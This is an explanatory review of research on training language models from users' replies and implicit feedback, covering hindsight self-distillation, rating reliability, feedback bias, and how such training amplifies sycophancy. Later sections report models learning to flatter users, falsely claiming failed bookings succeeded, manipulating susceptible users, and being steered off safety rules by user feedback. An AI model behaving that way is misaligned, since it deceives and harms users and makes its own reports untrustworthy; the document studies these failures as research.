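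Some examples suggest that shuffled replies would teach the model little. In one, the model drafted an email to a teammate. When the user then asked for a formal, professional tone, words like "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative advantages. When the next message was "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. Occasionally, though, an unrelated message produced slightly positive advantages, as if changing the subject were mild approval. That would be a mistake when dissatisfied users change the subject instead of complaining.

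### Personalization with simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to an individual user. Language models simulated all the users in these experiments.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the results. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. It did at least as well as the original model did when given a full description of the user's tastes in its prompt. In another run, the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

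A longer experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable in this setting. Qwen3-8B learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

Real users would be harder to learn from. The simulated users had instructions to comment only on the preferences in their profile, so they never changed the subject or asked for something else. The judge had the same profile and considered only style, with explicit instructions to ignore factual correctness. A shorter, friendlier summary could therefore win even if it was less accurate. The experiments show that a model's weights can be trained quickly on consistent comments about style, which is much easier than working out what a person wants from ordinary conversation.

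It is also unclear how long such training can remain stable. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest weights as the hindsight policy, their programming runs eventually became unstable, so they switched to a slowly changing version of the weights. The procedure for user replies also uses the latest weights, and its longest personalization run lasted 1,500 interactions.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, raise a different objection, that when a model learns from raw conversations, nobody can tell which preferences it has picked up or whether they will carry over to new situations. In their system, the model writes down guesses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. Both the ordinary and the hindsight policy see these guesses during training. With simulated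 users giving feedback on writing style, plain self-distillation beat the original model in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons, depending on the model. Adding the guesses and a summary of past conversations raised this to between 88.2% and 92.1%. The improvement is modest, but people can read and correct the written guesses, unlike changes to the weights.

### Does the method maximize what the user values?

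Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes the user's latent reward. They offer the argument as intuition, but its equations also show what the method can miss.

They first assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational in choosing a reply:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y,o))}{Z(x,y)}$$

Here $r(x,y,o)$ is how much the user values getting response $y$ and replying with $o$, $p(o \mid x)$ is how common that reply is in general, and $Z(x,y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of a response, $r(x,y)$, is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the replies the user might send.

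They also assume that a language model that reads the reply updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

The two equations are consistent only if $p(o \mid x)$ is the same in both. This means that how the user generally replies must match the average of their replies to everything the model might have written.

Dividing the second equation by $\pi(y \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives the advantage of the whole response, $\log p(o \mid x,y) - \log p(o \mid x)$. By the first equation, this equals $r(x,y,o) - \log Z(x,y)$. Averaging over the user's possible replies gives

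$$\mathbb{E}_o[A] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The researchers conclude that raising the advantage raises the reward, up to a normalization term. But that term depends on the response, unlike the rescaling factor in DPO, so it can cancel the difference in reward that training is supposed to detect.

The step before the substitution shows what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_o[A] = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{p(o \mid x,y)}{p(o \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(o \mid x,y) \,\|\, p(o \mid x)\big)$$

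Under the paper's assumptions, the expected advantage is the divergence between the replies users send after this response and the replies they send in general. It is never negative, and it is zero when the response has no effect on the reply. The advantages in the water example were mostly negative because they concerned one particular complaint, whereas this average covers all the replies a response might draw. The expected advantage therefore measures how distinctive the replies to a response are, which may not match how much the user likes the response.

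Suppose a model writes two versions of a summary. One is accurate and worth 5 to the user, and the other contains a wrong sales figure and is worth 0. The user doesn't notice the error, and replies to either version with "Thanks" 60% of the time and a new question 40% of the time. The expected advantage is zero for both versions, because $\log Z$ is 5 for the accurate summary and 0 for the faulty one. Training therefore doesn't favor the accurate summary, however many conversations the developer collects.

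Now suppose the user does notice, and the model writes the accurate version 80% of the time.

| Summary | User says "Thanks" | User says "That's wrong" | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Faulty | 10% | 90% | 0.92 |

The faulty summary has the higher expected advantage because complaints are rarer (26% of replies) and therefore more distinctive. If language models updated by Bayes' rule, training on these advantages would make the faulty summary more common.

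Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, derive the same quantity for feedback such as test results, also assuming Bayes' rule. They point out that a response can be informative about the feedback without showing any understanding of the problem. In one coding example, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Their correction recomputes the hindsight probabilities with an unrelated problem in the prompt and reduces the advantage of tokens that remain likely.

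The method for user replies probably avoids the worst of this problem because the Bayesian assumption is wrong for complaints. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a policy that is meant to follow Bayes' rule. Given some feedback, it writes responses likely to draw that feedback. They therefore give it praise when they want a good response, and note that giving it criticism would favor poor ones.

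In the water example, Bayes' rule favors the longer answer that the user complained about. Suppose users complain after half of the longer answers and 1% of the bare ones. After reading "I said YES or NO only", a Bayesian would raise the probability that the model wrote a longer answer from 60% to 99%. The hindsight policy lowers the probability of a longer answer, because it is prompted to use the complaint to write a better one. The proof's assumption that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule would therefore make the method fail in its own leading example, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

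The hindsight policy favors whatever the model thinks the user was asking for. If the model wrongly takes "figures" to mean charts, the policy will favor summaries with charts, and training will build that misreading into the weights. There is no rater or separate reward model to catch the error.

### Adding interpretation to the feedback

Several other projects from 2026 tried to make better use of the same kind of feedback, mostly with agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that showing an agent the result of its action produced only modest gains, so they also trained it to predict that result before seeing it. Compared with self-distillation alone, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 6.4 points on a set of customer-service tasks and by 10.7 points on tasks that involved writing code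 to operate apps. The feedback came largely from software, so it is unclear whether learning to predict a user's next message would help as much.

A written diagnosis seems to help as well. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), the hindsight policy receives the immediate result of an action, the final outcome of the task, and a diagnosis of the action. Compared with using all three, training with only the immediate result lowered the agent's score by 4.5 points, while training with only the diagnosis lowered it by only one point. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on their users' replies. It extracts both an evaluative and a directive signal from each reply, so it includes the separate judgment of quality that Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out.

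*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a second attempt after reading the feedback, then is trained to produce that attempt the first time. This takes more compute than rescoring the original response, but the model can learn from a complete correction that it might never have written without the feedback.

### When the user is a bad teacher

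This training can also teach a model to drop a safety rule. If a user praises an answer the model should have refused to give, or complains about a refusal, the hindsight policy (the model after it has seen the user's reply) may make the unsafe answer more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit continual personalization to steer a model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior, and that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Its tendency to ignore irrelevant messages doesn't prevent such steering, because an adversarial reply can be relevant. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they don't test this.

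*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can become progressively misaligned even without hostile users. Its simulated users offer encouragement or harmless style preferences and accept refusals without objection, so a filter that removed only malicious replies would let all of theirs through.

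## Whether replies are better evidence than ratings

Training on replies makes sense only if replies are good evidence of what people want. The case for preferring them to explicit ratings rests on four claims: ratings measure preferences poorly, replies come from a model's own users doing real tasks, replies are plentiful, and developers can correct for bias in who gives feedback. The last claim matters most because it is meant to make up for weaknesses in the second and third.

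### How well ratings measure preferences

Few people have an opinion about how good "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is as a reply to "Hello", but raters have to give it a number. In a dataset called PRISM, one person rated this exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such ratings non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give without holding an opinion.

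The researchers compared similar items rated by the same person and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt and response were identical both times. The researchers attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about a celebrity's merits as a role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one reading and evasive in the other. All 44 cases came from the inconsistent pairs, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, people's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time.

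Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms still changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise around a shared average. (The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the effect of filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the average only about half as far.) The scale itself may explain part of the gap between the halves, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

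Random errors alone would do less damage. If half of all raters click at random and the rest all prefer the short summary, the short summary still wins 75% of comparisons, and a reward model learns that it is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Their PluriHarms result concerns judgments of prompts, so it provides little direct evidence about preference pairs, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

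Replies avoid one of these problems, because a user with no opinion about a greeting can carry on without mentioning it. But people also construct preferences while they reply, like the user who wanted a funnier wedding toast only after reading the draft. Replies are also hard to test for consistency, since users rarely receive the same response twice. Ratings may therefore look worse than replies partly because researchers can check them for consistency.

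### What a rating is for

Whether an inconsistent rating is a defect depends on the rater's role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters who extend the designers' judgment apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to consider. Raters who supply evidence help the designers find out a fact or learn what a community thinks. Raters with authority have some right to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

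| What the rater does | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Supplies evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Supplies evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the finding |
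| Exercises authority | A random, representative sample | As a dispute to settle fairly, for example by majority vote |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for choosing raters. Anthropic's early work comes closer to seeking evidence, because Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

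Filtering out inconsistent raters makes sense if their job is to apply the designers' standards. But if the aim is to learn what a population thinks, the filter can distort the answer, because the PluriHarms annotators it would remove tended to find prompts less harmful than others did.

These distinctions also apply to replies. A user who asks for a shorter summary is entitled to decide how long it should be, and a paid rater has no say in it. But the same user's reply may be poor evidence of whether a sales figure is right. And by Coyne's standard, users who complain have no authority over how the model answers everyone else, because they aren't a representative sample.

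### Who gives feedback

Replies come from far more people than the 40 or so contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT, and this variety seems to help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in WildChat. Given the same amount of data, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users were more accurate.

However, developers don't have to rely on replies for judgments from real users in the middle of real tasks, because those users can also give ratings. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes collecting users' choices between two responses. The responses come from different models, or different versions of one model, which lets the system estimate how reliable each user's choices are and discard the poor ones. Someone who clicks without reading will pick each model about equally often, even if one is much better. A user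 with unusual tastes might also look careless by this measure, so the filter could remove real preferences along with the noise.

Users who volunteer ratings aren't typical either. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to click thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write a comment. Of 78 respondents who had given no feedback, 35% hadn't known they could. The respondents were mostly under 35, and some came from forums for active users, so the figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general. Paid raters have an advantage here because they must judge every response they receive, including those that would leave a user indifferent.

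Replies overrepresent people who have long conversations. About half of the feedback in Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample came in a user's fifth message or later. Someone who spends ten messages fixing one summary therefore supplies more training data than several people who got what they wanted on the first try.

Some users also want things a model should refuse, so they praise harmful answers and complain about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected about 572 of roughly 186,000 labels, or 0.3%. The smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with these corrections, but only 28.5% of the time without them. Leaving the errors in also raised its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to ordinary requests from 72.0% to 97.0%, which suggests that it had learned to favor answering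 almost anything.

### How much silence reveals

Replies with feedback are plentiful compared with ratings. In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback. But most replies contain no judgment of the response. When Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, it found negative feedback in 17%, positive feedback in 1% and neither in 82%. Other researchers counted more feedback, mainly because they defined it more broadly.

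It is tempting to treat a lack of complaints as approval. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a response, 2% of those praise it, and 10% of the dissatisfied complain. If $s$ is the share who are satisfied, $a$ the share of them who praise and $b$ the share of the others who complain, then

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{s(1-a)}{s(1-a) + (1-s)(1-b)} = \frac{0.686}{0.686 + 0.27} \approx 0.72$$

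Silence raises the probability that a user is satisfied only from 70% to about 72%, because 98% of satisfied users and 90% of dissatisfied ones are silent. If 60% of dissatisfied users complained, silence would raise the probability to 85%.

Ignoring the silent users creates a larger error. Out of a million responses, 14,000 would draw praise and 30,000 would draw complaints. A developer who counted only these would conclude that 32% of users were satisfied. Collecting ten million responses would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

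When dissatisfied users stay silent, the worse of two model versions can also look better. Suppose a new version satisfies only 60% of users, but its dissatisfied users give up sooner, so only 5% of them complain. The share of responses that draw complaints falls from 3% to 2%, even though fewer users are satisfied.

Peng and colleagues try to recover some of the missing approval by counting relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, on the view that an engaged user is probably satisfied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would treat some of the same questions, such as "Which year are these sales for?", as signs that the response left something out. The two approaches could therefore assign opposite labels to the same message.

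Peng and colleagues also relabel a neutral message as positive if the same user said something similar and positive within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples. Leaving them out lowered the smaller model's accuracy by two points on both chat and math, so the relabeling seems useful, although the researchers checked it on only 20 cases.

More examples of praise might not help much. In *DRIFT*'s experiments, training on complaints still worked better than training on praise even when both methods used about 4,000 examples, although the methods also differed in other ways.

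### Correcting for who gives feedback

In principle, a developer could estimate how likely each user is to give feedback and adjust for it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, ImplicitRM, but it is designed for behavior such as copying or sharing a response, not for replies.

The method assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act:

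$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the user copies the response, $Y^*$ is 1 if they like it, and $T$ is 1 if they would copy a response they liked. The user must therefore have liked any response they copied. If they didn't copy it, they may have liked it but not bothered to copy it, or they may have disliked it, in which case $T$ could be 0 or 1.

Learning preferences from what users copy is difficult because the data contain no definite negatives. A user may like a response without copying it. The data also have selection bias, because people copy some kinds of response more than others regardless of quality. They might paste a factual answer into a document but would rarely copy a friendly chat.

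ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for every response: $s$, that the user likes it, and $t$, that the user is inclined to act. If the user didn't copy the response, the probability that they liked it anyway is

$$w = \frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}$$

apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable. Suppose the current estimate of $s$ is 0.7 for both a factual answer and a friendly chat, while $t$ is 0.6 for the factual answer and 0.05 for the chat. If the user copies neither, the probability that they liked the factual answer falls to 48%, but for the chat it stays at 69%. A simpler method that treated every uncopied response as bad would count both as failures.

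For copied responses, $w$ is 1. The system then trains its estimate of $s$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[w_i \log s_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-s_i)\right]$$

A similar loss trains $t$. The system alternates between recomputing the weights and updating the two estimates, and $s$ becomes the reward.

To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with explicit labels, simulated which responses users would have copied, and hid the rest of the labels. The table shows how well each method recovered the true labels, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

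| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ImplicitRM, assuming no one likes a response without copying it | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, without learning who is inclined to act | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Both parts of the correction helped. The corrected method's advantage over the simplest method was largest when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of them did and 0.10 when 90% did. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, when trained with the corrected rewards, compared with 0.84 when trained with the simplest method's rewards.

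The researchers prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities for the different groups of users are correct. But copying data alone can't establish those probabilities, because they reveal only the product of $s$ and $t$. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of response, perhaps 30% like it and all of those copy it, or perhaps everyone likes it and 30% copy it. The training procedure doesn't settle which is true. Once $st$ matches the copying rate, the average target for $s$ is

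$$st \cdot 1 + (1-st)\cdot\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st} = s$$

so the loss gives no reason to change $s$, whether or not it is right. The same holds for $t$.

The good results must therefore depend on something besides the copying data, such as the starting estimates or what the underlying language model already represents about quality. In the main experiments, that model was itself a reward model, but the method also did well with ordinary Qwen and Llama models, so using a reward model can't be the whole explanation. The simulation doesn't show whether the estimates would be right for real users, who may copy for quite different reasons.

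Replies provide more information than copies because they include complaints. But a developer still observes only how often users praise or complain, and has to infer what share are satisfied and how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users speak up. The values in each of the three rows below would produce praise after 1.4% of responses and complaints after 3%.

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who praise | Dissatisfied users who complain |
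|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 70% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 30% |

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence from silent users. The developer can ask a random sample of users for a rating, ideally with some incentive. The incentive matters because the users who ignore the request are also a self-selected group. Ratings are therefore useful even to a developer who learns mainly from replies.

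### Experiments that compare the signals

An early attempt to learn from replies without ratings used conversations with BlenderBot, a public chatbot. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes models that generate several candidate responses and pick one based on predictions such as how long or how positive the user's later messages will be. Judges preferred some of these models' responses to the original chatbot's. This shows that replies contain useful information, but not whether they contain more than ratings do.

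*WildReward* offers a broader comparison, using benchmarks that test whether a reward model can pick the better response. The table compares the larger version's scores with those of Athene-RM-8B, the reward model Jin and colleagues used to filter rewrites, and with the best score among eight conventional reward models, including Athene.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Athene-RM-8B | Best conventional model |
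|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 69.7 | 51.4 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 62.0 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on correctness and on the hard cases, where the worse response has a more appealing style. The conventional models did slightly better at predicting people's choices. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, which would train a reward model not to score answers higher for being long. This is plausible, and it would mean that replies and choices are good evidence of different things. But WildReward builds on Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind most of its competitors, and the amount of training data also differed. Training Qwen3 on a similar number of explicit choices would show how much of the advantage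 comes from the replies.

Replies and ratings may agree when averaged over many conversations. A study of ChatGPT use, quoted in National Review, found that requests for information or advice scored higher than other uses both on an automatic measure of user satisfaction and in direct user feedback. Labels for individual conversations are much less certain. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, people who judged the quality of interactions to validate that automatic measure hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.13). Errors in individual labels can cancel out in an average over a million conversations, but a model trained on those labels learns from each error.

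Jin and colleagues compared replies against no feedback, not against ratings. Chang and colleagues came closer to a matched test, but they studied mouse movements and gaze instead of replies. Paid workers asked questions about topics they chose and picked the better of two responses shown side by side. A website recorded their mouse position and gaze about ten times a second.

Reward models given only the text predicted 55% of the workers' choices, little better than guessing. The researchers think this was because the responses rarely contained errors that someone new to the topic would notice. Adding features such as how far the worker had read in each response raised accuracy to 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

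They then trained eight small language models with variants of DPO, using the same pairs of responses but taking the preference labels from different sources. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. The last column shows the improvement over the same models before this training, with a standard error of about 0.05.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy at predicting choices | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
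| Workers' explicit choices | – | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Predictions from gaze, without mouse data | 61% | 0.11 |
| Predictions from mouse data, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Predictions from both | 64% | 0.19 |

Labels predicted from mouse data improved the models about three times as much as the choices did. This is surprising, since the predictor had learned from those choices and disagreed with more than a third of them. One explanation is that many choices were close to arbitrary, as Ghafouri and colleagues would expect, and the mouse data helped identify those that reflected a real preference.

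The training method also differed. The researchers trained on the predictions with a version of DPO that gives confident labels more weight, but they used ordinary DPO for the explicit choices because a click has no confidence level. The weighting can't explain the whole difference in results, because text-based predictions also had it and gained only 0.12. Still, asking workers how strongly they preferred a response would have made the comparison fairer.

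The scores are uncertain too. In a separate check on two of the label sources, GPT-4.1 mini scored the average improvement from training at 0.47 for both. But human judges rated responses 0.41 points worse after training on text-based predictions and 0.38 points better after training on mouse and gaze data.

Even if the advantage is real, mouse data can't replace ratings in this system, because the predictor needs explicit choices to learn what the movements mean. It also can't score a response until someone has read it, so unlike an ordinary reward model, it can't score the new responses a model writes during RLHF.

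## When a model influences the feedback it learns from

The methods described so far treat a user's rating or reply as a report of how good the user thought the response was. People make mistakes, and many never give feedback, but a better response should still get better feedback on average. This fails when the response also changes what the user believes or expects, because the model can then get better feedback without serving the user better.

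In Jeon and colleagues' formula, praise depends on how a response compares with what the user expected, so a model can influence praise by lowering expectations. For example, if the model first warns that a report is unusually hard to summarize, the same summary is more likely to draw praise.

### A pleasing answer and a useful one

Suppose a user has written a report with a wrong sales total and asks whether it is ready for the board. The model can respond either "It's excellent, send it" or "The sales total is wrong, so fix that first." An accurate report is worth 5 to the user, a faulty one −5 because the board will notice, and the effort of fixing the total subtracts 1.

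Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish what a response seems to be worth when the user reads it from what it turns out to be worth. In simplified form, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}[U(s,y)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,y)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the total is right, and $U(s,y)$ is how well things go for a user who acts on response $y$ in that state. The user's belief after reading the response is $b_y$, while $P$ is an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on what the model told the user. (Hindsight here means knowing the outcome. The hindsight policy, a different idea, sees only the user's reply.)

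If the flattering response leaves the user 95% sure that the report is accurate, they expect 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5, or 4.5, from sending it.

| Response | Value when the user reads it | Value after the board meeting |
|---|---|---|
| "It's excellent, send it." | 4.5 | −5 |
| "The sales total is wrong, so fix that first." | 4 | 4 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user prefers the flattering response in 62% of comparisons made immediately and the candid one in more than 99.9% of those made after the meeting. The user rates honestly both times, but the immediate ratings depend on a belief the user got from the model.

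Training enlarges the difference. Suppose the model starts by flattering 20% of such users, and RLHF's $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the old policy, is 0.25. Training on immediate feedback raises that share to 65%, while training on feedback after the meeting lowers it to almost zero.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in general. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and here it means agreeing with a false belief. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when

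$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{disagrees}\right]$$

where both averages are over responses the old policy would write. When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the model little, this amounts to asking which kind of response has the higher average reward. But when training pushes harder, a few very popular responses can decide the outcome. Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 1, while nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0.5 and the tenth scores 3.5. Agreeing responses then average only 0.8. If the model agrees 20% of the time at first, training with a $\beta$ of 4 lowers that slightly, to 19.7%, but training with a $\beta$ of 1 raises it to 31%. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

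People tend to prefer flattering responses in the moment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

### The GPT-4o update

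The best-known case in a real product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

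The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it hasn't published a comparison that separates their effects.

Testing before release did not catch the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small group of users went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses, and how much people use the product. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do well on these measures, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that the same kind of feedback had helped to cause.

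### Engagement as a training target

A developer can also reward a model for keeping people talking. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* compared several such targets using 3.1 million messages from the chatbot BlenderBot and users' replies to them. For each target, a classifier picked the response it rated most likely to get the desired reaction from 20 candidates. Crowdworkers compared these responses with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons the new response won minus the share it lost.

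| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Aiming for any reply produced the highest share of controversial messages, perhaps because provoking people gets them to answer. Aiming for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, although the researchers note that a chatbot tuned this way might also avoid serious subjects. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 responses per row, so the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% may amount to only seven responses. The difference between 24.5% and 8.5% is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers only chose among responses the chatbot had already written,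 and training it on these targets could have had larger effects.

Meta has used engagement as the goal for a product with millions of users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who did, how much they used them (depth). In week-long randomized trials, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

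The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two responses. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five reactions from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback. Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs up proved consistent enough to use, and then only to help choose example responses for the model to imitate. The researchers considered even these two unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

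- Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, so the prediction favored long answers over questions.
- Thumbs up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the activity without judging the response.
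- The predictions relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

The two usable signals were reliable only in that they largely agreed with the reward model built from annotators' choices, which was itself meant to predict engagement. Neither signal shows that people were better off. The BlenderBot study's worst target, any reply at all, is almost the same as continuing the conversation. A character that kept someone chatting longer than they wanted would also raise Meta's measure of depth.

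Annotators' choices did not prevent the model from exploiting its reward either. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%. But depth fell by 2.9% in the trial with real users, and a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

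Most of the experiments on replies described earlier used logs of conversations with other models, so the model in training couldn't affect the feedback. It could learn what already pleased people but couldn't try out new ways to please them. It can do so when a company releases a model, trains it on the reactions and releases it again. Companies have another reason to repeat this cycle, because fresh data works better. At Meta, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than prompts from earlier versions did.

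### Which users the model learns to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of this cycle. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice on a risky decision, or political discussion. The model learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, and to claim success when a booking failed in a way the user couldn't see. In the emotional-support setting, it learned to treat susceptible users differently even when they made up only 2% of users. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

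The model could target those users because their messages revealed who they were. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when messages don't reveal this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster was at fault.

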